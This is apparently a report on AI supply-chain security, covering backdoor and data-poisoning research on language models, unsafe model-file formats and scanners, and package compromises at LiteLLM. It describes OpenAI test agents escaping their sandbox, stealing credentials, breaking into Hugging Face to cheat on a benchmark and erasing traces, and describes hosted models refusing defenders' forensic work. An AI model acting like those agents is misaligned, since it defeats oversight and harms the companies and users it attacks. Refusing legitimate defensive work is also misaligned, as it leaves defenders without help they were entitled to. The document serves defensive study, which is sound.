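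The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For each model, the table below shows what share of the standard training set those tokens made up and how many poisoned documents an attacker would need if the old 0.1% assumption were right.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
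| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 154,800 |

The poisoned share fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well. At the odds that Graf and colleagues estimated, placing 154,800 documents would take attempts on about 120 million random pages, compared with 190,000 pages for 250 documents. This comparison is rough, since a comment is much shorter than 1,680 tokens and filters are more likely to catch gibberish. But it means that a growing training set no longer protects a model by diluting the poison, and it gives attackers more places to plant it.

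Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor that made Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that these experiments do not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading models. The team did not test whether its backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a side experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights, more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output to German.

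### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Hu and colleagues tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive further training. Their models were agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and the trigger was meant to make them download and run a program from the attacker's server. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models further on only clean data, using examples of good answers, comparisons of better and worse answers, and automatically graded command-line tasks.

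The backdoor survived all of this and was stronger in larger models. The most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. After the clean training, this trigger made the smallest model issue the malicious command on 13.1% of the test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. These percentages count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. This gives higher rates than a single attempt would, but a widely used agent would also encounter the trigger many times. The largest model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

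The form of the poison also mattered. Documents that stated the rule in plain prose, such as technical notes, reached 92.7% in the largest model, while sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean data easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves a false "fact" uncorrected.

Their attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times the number Souly and colleagues used. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. More complex behaviour may therefore need more documents, and nobody has shown that the required number stays constant for backdoors of this kind.

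Clean training worked much better against the poison that Graf and colleagues tested. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included planted comments favouring one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. When these comments made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model preferred the planted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points. It was less effective in smaller models, and in the smallest the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

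One likely reason the results conflict is that the brand preference had no trigger. Training on ordinary conversations can shift a general preference, but those conversations rarely contain a secret trigger, so the training rarely corrects the model's response to it. This explanation remains untested because the experiments also differed in model size and in the kind of later training.

### Harm that appears only in combination

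Developers often check training data in separate batches, but a batch that has no effect by itself can still be dangerous. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a poisoned batch can create a backdoor that the batch alone does not produce.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German. They then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model's outputs can carry faint statistical traces of its instructions, and another copy of the same model can pick these up in training. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered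 in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that did not. Longer training on the original 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

The likely cause is that the name Michael and the task of continuing a series of numbers always occur together in the poisoned lists. The model cannot learn from these lists alone which of the two goes with German, and it mostly associates German with the task, which is the stronger signal. Ordinary conversation doesn't include the task, so the German trait doesn't appear. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

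Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. On ordinary prompts that contain the trigger, the trained model shows a fraction L of the trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c represent the pull of training towards the original model. They act like counts of imaginary clean examples, where a is the number that contain only the task and c is the number that contain only the trigger.

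L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, using the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The 76% is close to the observed 72%, but this is not evidence for the formula, since the researchers did not fit the constants to the data. The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

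The effect also appeared in an image classifier, where adding clean digits raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. In another experiment, the team trained Qwen3-8B only on examples of a model gaming its grading, each paired with an instruction to do so. Under that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers (broadly, harmful or ill-intentioned ones) to 6.7% of questions. When the team replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%, with hardly any change under normal instructions. The team tested only small models and did not test pretraining, but the results are a good reason to test models trained on the final mixture of data, not just on each supplier's batch.

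Harmless-looking parts can also combine into an attack outside the training data. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered two files that developers often distribute with a model: a wrapper program, which prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs, and a settings file. They left the model's weights and training data unchanged. The wrapper changed the model's answers only if both files passed a hidden check, so a reviewer inspecting either file alone could easily miss the danger. The method worked with fifteen models.

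Despite its name, this attack is not data poisoning, and a clean dataset does not protect against it. A single malicious developer supplies both files. The check also needs a secret key on the system that runs the model, so the attacker must have some influence over the installation. Arif and colleagues propose software that verifies the wrapper and records its behaviour while the model runs. Reviewing the two files together would also make sense.

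### What the defences assume about the attacker

Source control means restricting which texts a model trains on, and it works if attackers cannot write to the approved sources. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to flag new text from users. Removing comments would block the attack they studied but would also discard genuine discussion. It would not stop someone who edits Wikipedia or buys an expired domain, because the developer already trusts those sources. Storing a hash of each page when selecting it would reveal later changes, but not poison that was already there.

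Filtering depends on poison looking different from ordinary text. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports tests of several scanners on prompts for a model that handles both text and images. The best one, a gibberish detector, flagged 70% of prompts that used lookalike characters as the trigger, but only 4–6% of those that used an ordinary word. The plain prose that Hu and colleagues used would probably be hard to filter for the same reason.

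If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, even an excellent filter has limited value. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents would still let through 250 of 25,000. The attacker would have to plant a hundred times as many documents, which may deter some attackers, but a well-funded one could still succeed.

Filters are weaker still when the attacker can practise against them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a screen similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately gave Claude access to the screen, and an outsider without it would find the task harder. Anthropic also relies on other defences. The result is a reason to keep the details of a screen secret and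 to limit how often anyone can test data against it.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, depends on attackers copying and pasting. It made no difference in tests by Graf and colleagues, which compared whole documents, because the same comment can appear on many different pages. Attackers can also use a language model to write many variations. Having a model rewrite the training text is more promising. In the same research, rewriting removed odd strings and gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Rewriting therefore works much better against crude triggers than against propaganda.

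Later safety training helps if its examples involve the planted behaviour. They plausibly would if the behaviour is a general bias, but a developer who does not know a trigger cannot write examples that contain it. Developers also cannot assume that clean data will always weaken poison, given what Clarke and colleagues found.

Backdoor detection examines the finished model, so operators can use it even on downloaded models whose training data they never see. Most methods assume that the trigger is a fixed string. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests them on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective by trying candidate strings and ranking them by how often they set off the bad behaviour. This works only if the real trigger is among the candidates. Three methods that instead construct a string by mathematical optimisation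 never found the trigger. They produced strings that break the safety training of almost any model, so these strings can't be used to tell whether someone has planted a backdoor.

Another approach relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned text. A scanner has the model generate text freely and searches the output for fragments that might be triggers. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), one such scanner found the trigger of a publicly released backdoored model but flagged none of 18 models whose poisoning used no explicit trigger. Pieces of the planted content appeared in the output of all 18, but the scanner missed them because it was searching for triggers.

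Triggers based on a topic or tone are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to that trigger.

A scanner can also look for the planted output instead of the trigger. The method BAIT gives a model the first token of a possible planted response and checks whether the model always continues the same way. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT misses poisoned models and raises false alarms when it scans models that write code, because code is highly structured.

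Since developers cannot guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent may do. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command. They offer little protection when the harm is in the answer itself, such as a biased recommendation or a subtle flaw in code.

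## Malicious model files and datasets on sharing platforms

An attacker can upload a
malicious model or dataset to a model hub and wait for people to download it, without having to influence how anyone trains a model. Some uploads contain code that takes over a computer when a program opens the file. Others contain a model that works normally until someone uses it in a particular way. The hubs are also exposed because they open many uploaded files automatically, which let intruders into Hugging Face in July 2026.

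### What happens when a program loads a model

Loading a model means reading its weights from a file and rebuilding its arrangement of layers in memory. The risk depends partly on the file format.

Pickle, a storage format built into the Python programming language, carries the best-known risk. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order when a program opens the file. Most of the instructions only restore numbers and lists, but some make the interpreter fetch a function and call it with values from the file. Although legitimate models need these calls to rebuild their components, an attacker can use them to run commands with all the permissions of the person who opened the file, before the model has produced any output.

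Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and labels that describe how to arrange them, so it contains no instructions to run. Many developers have switched to it, but pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Nvidia, IBM and OpenAI had all published some of these, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

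Pickle remains in use partly because it is convenient. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats that five widely used machine-learning libraries recommend. A pickle file can restore a complete model in one step, whereas a file of bare weights is unusable until the user supplies the model's structure separately. If the user copies the code for that structure from an untrusted source, they may still run malicious code.

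| Format | What the file holds | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, ordinary loading | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | Code can run during loading |
| Pickle, weights-only loading | The same, but the loader accepts only numbers and simple types | The structure has to come from separate code |
| Keras archive | Weights and a text description of the structure | Flaws in how the loader acts on the description |
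| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | The graph can include harmful operations |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph built from a limited list of operations | Low, but the format suits running a model better than training it further |
| Safetensors | Numbers and labels | The structure has to come from separate code |

### Configuration files, remote code and impostors

Most models come with a configuration file, a short text description of the layers and their settings. Text cannot run by itself, but the library that loads the model acts on it. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a "safe mode" that is supposed to block code hidden in a model's description. Digregorio and colleagues found three flaws in it. Keras checked too little of what a description asked it to load, trusted its own internal functions too much, and silently ignored safe mode for files in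 an older format. They also found three flaws in Skops, a library advertised as a secure way to share models. In two of them, Skops checked one part of a description and then acted on another. All six flaws let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

The Keras maintainers fixed all three of theirs. During the discussions, however, Google's security team said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary and conceded that the label was "maybe a poor name". In a survey by the same researchers, such wording led users to trust the settings.

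Some models need their own code as well as a configuration file. If a model has a new design, the popular Transformers library may not yet contain the code to run it, so the author puts that code in the model's repository. Users can set an option that lets the library download and run that code. Doing so carries the same danger as loading a pickle file, even when the weights are in safetensors. The author can also change the code later, and users who do not specify an exact version will receive the change the next time they load the model.

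Attackers sometimes rely on a convincing name. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that masks personal details in text. SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter* describes how an attacker registered the account name Open-OSS on Hugging Face, published a repository called privacy-filter and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. Someone skimming a list of popular models could mistake the repository for the open-source copy of the real release.

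The fake, which came to light in May, was available for about 18 hours. Its loading program installed software that stole browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallet phrases and other credentials. A safe format for the weights would not have protected anyone who ran this program. The security company HiddenLayer linked the fake to another account's six similar uploads, which imitated other sought-after models, and a package on npm delivered the same malware. Hugging Face disabled the repositories, but this did not help people whose credentials the attacker already had.

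### What file scanners catch and miss

Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues reviewed, only Hugging Face documented active scanning of uploads. It checks for known malware, suspicious pickle instructions and accidentally published credentials, and uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. The other four (Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub) relied mostly on the file format or the user for safety. The researchers showed that an attacker could still use Hugging Face to distribute files that exploit the Keras and Skops flaws without its scanners detecting them.

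Qin and colleagues tested three pickle scanners: ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan, the last of which Hugging Face uses. Some failures happened before analysis began, because a model file can be an archive containing pickle data, and a scanner may not look for that data in the same places as the library that loads it. All three scanners failed to process seven test files that exploited this difference. Other failures came from misreading the pickle instructions. ModelScan processed two files that used a new type of attack and flagged neither.

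False alarms were a bigger everyday problem. The scanners classify a file mainly by the names of the functions it fetches, but harmless and malicious files can use the same function. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it managed to scan (25.4%), and Fickling flagged nearly all of them. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in the larger survey "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in images.

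A high false-alarm rate makes a scanner much less useful when malicious files are rare. If ten of every 10,000 pickle files are malicious, a scanner that catches all ten but wrongly flags 25.4% of the rest raises about 2,550 alarms, of which only one in 255 is real. Few people would keep investigating them. In the survey, about a third of the scanned pickle files on Hugging Face carried a "caution" or "unsafe" label.

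The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, judges a file by what it does with each function. It simulates the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, records which functions the file would call and with what values, and has a language model judge whether those calls are normal for rebuilding a model. In a test on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, one alarm in eight would be real in the example above. The test may somewhat overstate DITTO's accuracy, because the researchers assembled the test set themselves and included attacks they had discovered. DITTO may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, because its language model reads material that an attacker wrote.

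Another approach is to open the file on an isolated computer and watch what happens. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that does this. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but caught only 47 of 84 malicious ones. Five of the missed files needed software packages that the test computer lacked, and ModelShield caught them once the packages were installed. Four others were aimed at Windows, and another four crashed before doing anything. One was a harmless file mislabelled as malicious. PickleScan missed only five malicious files in the same collection, but it raised 16 false alarms. The two methods fail for different reasons, so a hub could reasonably use both, with ModelShield's results used to choose which PickleScan alarms to investigate first.

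### Malicious code and malicious weights

None of these scanners examines what a model has learned. They check files for instructions that could run on the computer, and they can't distinguish the weights of a model with a backdoor from any other numbers. A poisoned model in safetensors format can therefore pass every file check. A file with malicious code can also contain excellent weights, so the model answers well while the code steals credentials.

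Malicious code and backdoors need different remedies. Saving the weights of a pickle model in safetensors removes the code but preserves any backdoor. Fine-tuning has a similar effect if the developer saves the result in a clean file, because the new model inherits behaviour from its parent but not necessarily malicious code. Finding bad behaviour requires testing the model itself, which is difficult because the tester has to guess an unknown trigger.

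An attacker can add a hidden branch to a model's structure that changes its answers when a trigger appears. A scanner has some chance of spotting the branch because it is part of the model's description. Protect AI also calls this a backdoor in its database of risky models, so readers may wrongly assume that its scans cover backdoors in the weights.

### How flagged models spread

A warning on a model hub helps only if it reaches the people who use the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for traces elsewhere of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as risky in January 2026. They searched for the models' exact names on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They also used the models' records to trace fine-tuned descendants and searched Spaces, the public applications hosted on Hugging Face.

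| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Parents of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One sentiment-classification model appeared in all four places. It had about 655,000 downloads, and its name was in the code of 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. Scanners had never checked most of the 24, so a user of one of them might see no warning.

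Code can mention a model without loading it, and the most frequently mentioned model was a small one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. The researchers therefore looked more closely at 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program and searched the graphs for recurring patterns around the model's name. Some programs passed the name straight to a loading function. Others stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only after a practical check, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

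Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether the way a program loaded a model matched the specific danger in the warning. They found 554 risky load paths, nearly all of which could trigger code during loading. In 272 cases, the loading function had no safeguard against this. In another 261, the function had a safety setting, but the developer had left it out or turned it off. Separately, 48 load paths explicitly allowed remote code. The researchers did not run the programs. A missing setting is also not always dangerous, because some libraries make their defaults safer in newer versions.

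The study measures the spread of warnings, some of which are probably wrong. The flagged model with the most descendants, 100 of the 419, was a YOLO model, and so were most of the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". The count of 16,977 is therefore a poor estimate of how many malicious models are in circulation. The lack of any check in the code is still worrying, because a program that ignores all warnings will miss the correct ones.

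Developers recognise the problem. An earlier study by Nguyen, Le and Babar used a text classifier to collect 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub, then analysed a sample of 753. Unsafe loading was among the most frequent complaints, and concrete fixes for problems with models and data were scarce.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Sharing platforms are often the first to open the files uploaded to them. Hugging Face, for example, uses computers called dataset workers to open uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used these workers to break into Hugging Face.

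OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They then looked for the answers to the test, and Hugging Face was a likely place to find them. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, according to the summary of its investigation in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

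The agents worked from a computer outside both companies. A customer of the cloud provider Modal had left an application open to anyone on the internet, and the agents took it over. On 10 July, one agent also found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset. It shared them with the others, according to the technical report OpenAI published after its investigation.

On 11 July the agents uploaded a specially built dataset. When a worker opened it, the worker returned some of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. A second flaw made workers treat part of a dataset's configuration as commands, which let the agents run their own code, eventually on 41 workers. Nobody at Hugging Face had to download a file or click a link, because the workers routinely processed strangers' datasets.

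The agents moved from the workers into the rest of the network. They gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines and used credentials stored there to enter several clusters, which are groups of computers that engineers manage as one system. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also collected credentials for cloud accounts, the staff messaging system, code repositories and the private network that protects them. They sent commands and stolen data through public datasets on Hugging Face itself.

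Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring possible targets |
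| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving into clusters and networks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and removing traces |

Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' actions failed. A human intruder might give up after thousands of failures, or at least need days to get through them, but the agents tried something else. Nearly half of the recovered actions took place on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

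The agents gained extensive access inside Hugging Face, but the company says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The agents also read technical records of search queries and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. Investigators found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that the company's published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean.

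On 13 July the agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, proposed a change and set off the automated process that tests new code. Nobody merged the change and no altered software reached users. Intruders with this much access and a different aim might have tried to tamper with popular models or packages, which could have been much worse for everyone who relies on the hub. The agents' narrow goal probably limited the damage as much as Hugging Face's defences did.

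When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems started a separate investigation. A day later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that the account used to store the files also appeared in its own evidence.

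OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intrusion came from two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model never intended for release. The research model was responsible for most of the activity. The connection emerged a week after the intrusion ended and depended on both companies comparing their findings.

### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system that sorts security alerts first revealed the intrusion. Staff then wanted language models to work out the order of the attack and list the stolen credentials from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part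 of that work".

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The model helped them decode most of the agents' encrypted commands and finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running it in-house also kept the attack data, which contained credentials, inside the company.

A safeguard that checks only the text of a request cannot reliably distinguish defenders from attackers in such cases, because a defender who asks what a piece of attack code does may send the same text as an attacker who wants to improve it. Providers can give verified security teams wider access instead of loosening the safeguard for everyone, which would also help attackers. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for such access after the incident. This access is most useful if a team arranges it in advance.

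Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an incident, and says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards. The advice is sound, but smaller organisations may lack the hardware to follow it. The emergency model is also part of the AI supply chain, and a team that downloads one during an attack has no time to check it before giving it the organisation's most sensitive data.

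### How far safe formats, scanning and isolation help

Safe formats give the most protection for the least effort. An organisation that accepts only safetensors and refuses remote code removes the easiest way to attack its computers through a model, without having to recognise particular attacks. It will have to convert some models or do without them. Restricting what a pickle file may do protects less and also blocks some harmless models. PickleBall, a loader that takes this approach, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 YOLO models. A loader that only reads numbers gives an attacker far less to exploit than one that rebuilds arbitrary objects, although, as Digregorio and colleagues point out, no format can guarantee safe loading because the software that reads the file may have flaws of its own.

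Scanning works better for hubs than for individual users. A hub can run several scanners on every upload and have specialists examine the alarms, while a user mostly sees a label and has to guess what it means. A clean result shows only that the scanner found nothing it was built to look for. Hubs could make warnings more useful by extending them to models fine-tuned from a flagged one and, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, by showing them when a program requests the model. Cryptographic signing can confirm who published a file, which would help against impostors but not against a dishonest publisher.

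Isolated loading limits the damage when the other measures fail. The user opens the file on a computer or in a sandbox that has no internet access, no valuable credentials and no route to other systems. Malicious code may still run there, but it can't steal valuable credentials or send data out. The user can then save the weights in the safetensors format and take only that file out.

Isolation can fall short in practice. Hugging Face's dataset workers ran in containers, which separate programs from one another, but they could still reach credentials for other systems and the network connections needed to use them. Any organisation that automatically processes files from strangers has the same problem, whether the files are models, datasets or ordinary documents. Isolation also cannot protect against a backdoor in a model's weights, because the model eventually has to leave the closed environment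 and work with real data.

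## Compromised software packages and release systems

Developers who never download an untrusted model still install software packages that other people wrote. A package normally runs with the permissions of the person or system that installs it. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore run code on thousands of computers without breaking into each one.

### How one command installs many packages

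A developer can install a package with one command. The installer downloads the package from a registry, reads its list of dependencies, downloads those too, and repeats this until nothing is missing.

The installer also chooses a version of each package. A project can pin a dependency, naming the exact version it will accept, or take the newest version. Taking the newest version brings in bug fixes automatically but risks installing a malicious release.

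Packages can run code before anyone deliberately uses them. The table shows when the code ran in 2026 attacks on three projects: LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many companies' models; TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications; and Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents.

| When the code runs | Ordinary purpose | Malicious releases in 2026 |
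|---|---|---|
| During installation | Preparing the package for the user's computer | TanStack (May), Tensorlake (October) |
| When a program imports the package | Setting the package up for use | LiteLLM 1.82.7 (March) |
| Whenever Python starts | Adjusting settings for every Python program | LiteLLM 1.82.8 (March), LiteLLM 1.107.0 (October) |

Malicious code that runs whenever Python starts is awkward to investigate. Even starting Python to check whether a computer had the October release triggered it, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM advised victims to delete the malicious files without using Python.

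AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Attackers register the invented names, so anyone who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's package. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) warns that this risk grows as agents install dependencies with little human review. Amazon's analysts have also seen attackers split malicious behaviour across several packages. One might hold encrypted data and another the code to decrypt it, so a scanner that examines each package separately finds nothing wrong.

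### From one stolen credential to the next package

Malicious packages often search for credentials, because a stolen publishing token lets the attacker release another malicious package under a trusted name. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, which started with a security tool, worked this way.

JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes how attackers compromised LiteLLM by first publishing a malicious version of Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's release pipeline automatically installed the latest Trivy during builds, so the malicious copy ran in the pipeline and stole the credentials stored there. The attackers, whom researchers linked to TeamPCP, then used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), gives the same cause.

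Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public source code. However, the attack was discovered because the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). Malware that didn't crash might have stayed on PyPI for longer.

VentureBeat (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The attack also led to a breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The intruders copied four terabytes of data, including references to Meta's training methods, and Meta suspended the partnership. A compromised scanner had exposed information about Meta through LiteLLM and Mercor.

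In August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. The domains included those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. A company's domain in the archive suggests that some data connected with the company leaked, but does not prove that attackers entered its network.

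### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM moved to a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). IT-Administrator reports that the team also signed its releases and allowed only an account tied to a particular office laptop to publish them. In October an attacker got past these measures, starting with a key that LiteLLM had exposed in May.

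The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) recounts the events as LiteLLM's own investigation found them. On 27 May the team accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to a tool it used for running AI agents. It quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Deleting the file did not make the key safe, because someone might already have copied it.

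On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token from it. LiteLLM had given the tool this token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's permissions, far more access than the agents needed. The attacker used it to obtain the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

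A LiteLLM release normally needed an engineer to start it and the account on the office device to approve it. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and could act as both. The original rule might have stopped the release, since a remote intruder could not easily operate the office device. However, someone with an owner's permissions might have found a way to change the rule.

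The attacker also made the pipeline take its source code from a lookalike repository, whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version. In its final account, LiteLLM traces the token leak to the exposed key, whereas early reports attributed it to log files.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Distance from the release |
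|---|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key and does not revoke it | 147 days before |
| 10 October | The attacker takes the owner's token | 11 days before |
| 21 October, 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI | – |
| By about 11:45 | Several security companies spot the attack | Within 6 minutes |
| 12:06 | An outside researcher reports it | 27 minutes after |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the release | 1 hour 44 minutes after |
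| 14:20 | Docker Hub, a registry of container images, no longer offers the malicious version | 2 hours 41 minutes after |
| About 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen cloud credentials | About 4½ hours after |

TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies detected the attack on LiteLLM within six minutes, but the compromised package stayed on PyPI for another 98. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a count by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads in all. If those downloads arrived at a steady rate, only about 2,800 took place in the first six minutes, so faster detection would have prevented few downloads, whereas suspending the release at the first credible warning could have prevented most.

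The longest delay came before the release, when the exposed key worked for 136 days before the attacker took the owner's token. Revoking the key at any point in that time would have closed this route. Time to exploit does not measure this delay, because the attacker simply logged in with a valid key.

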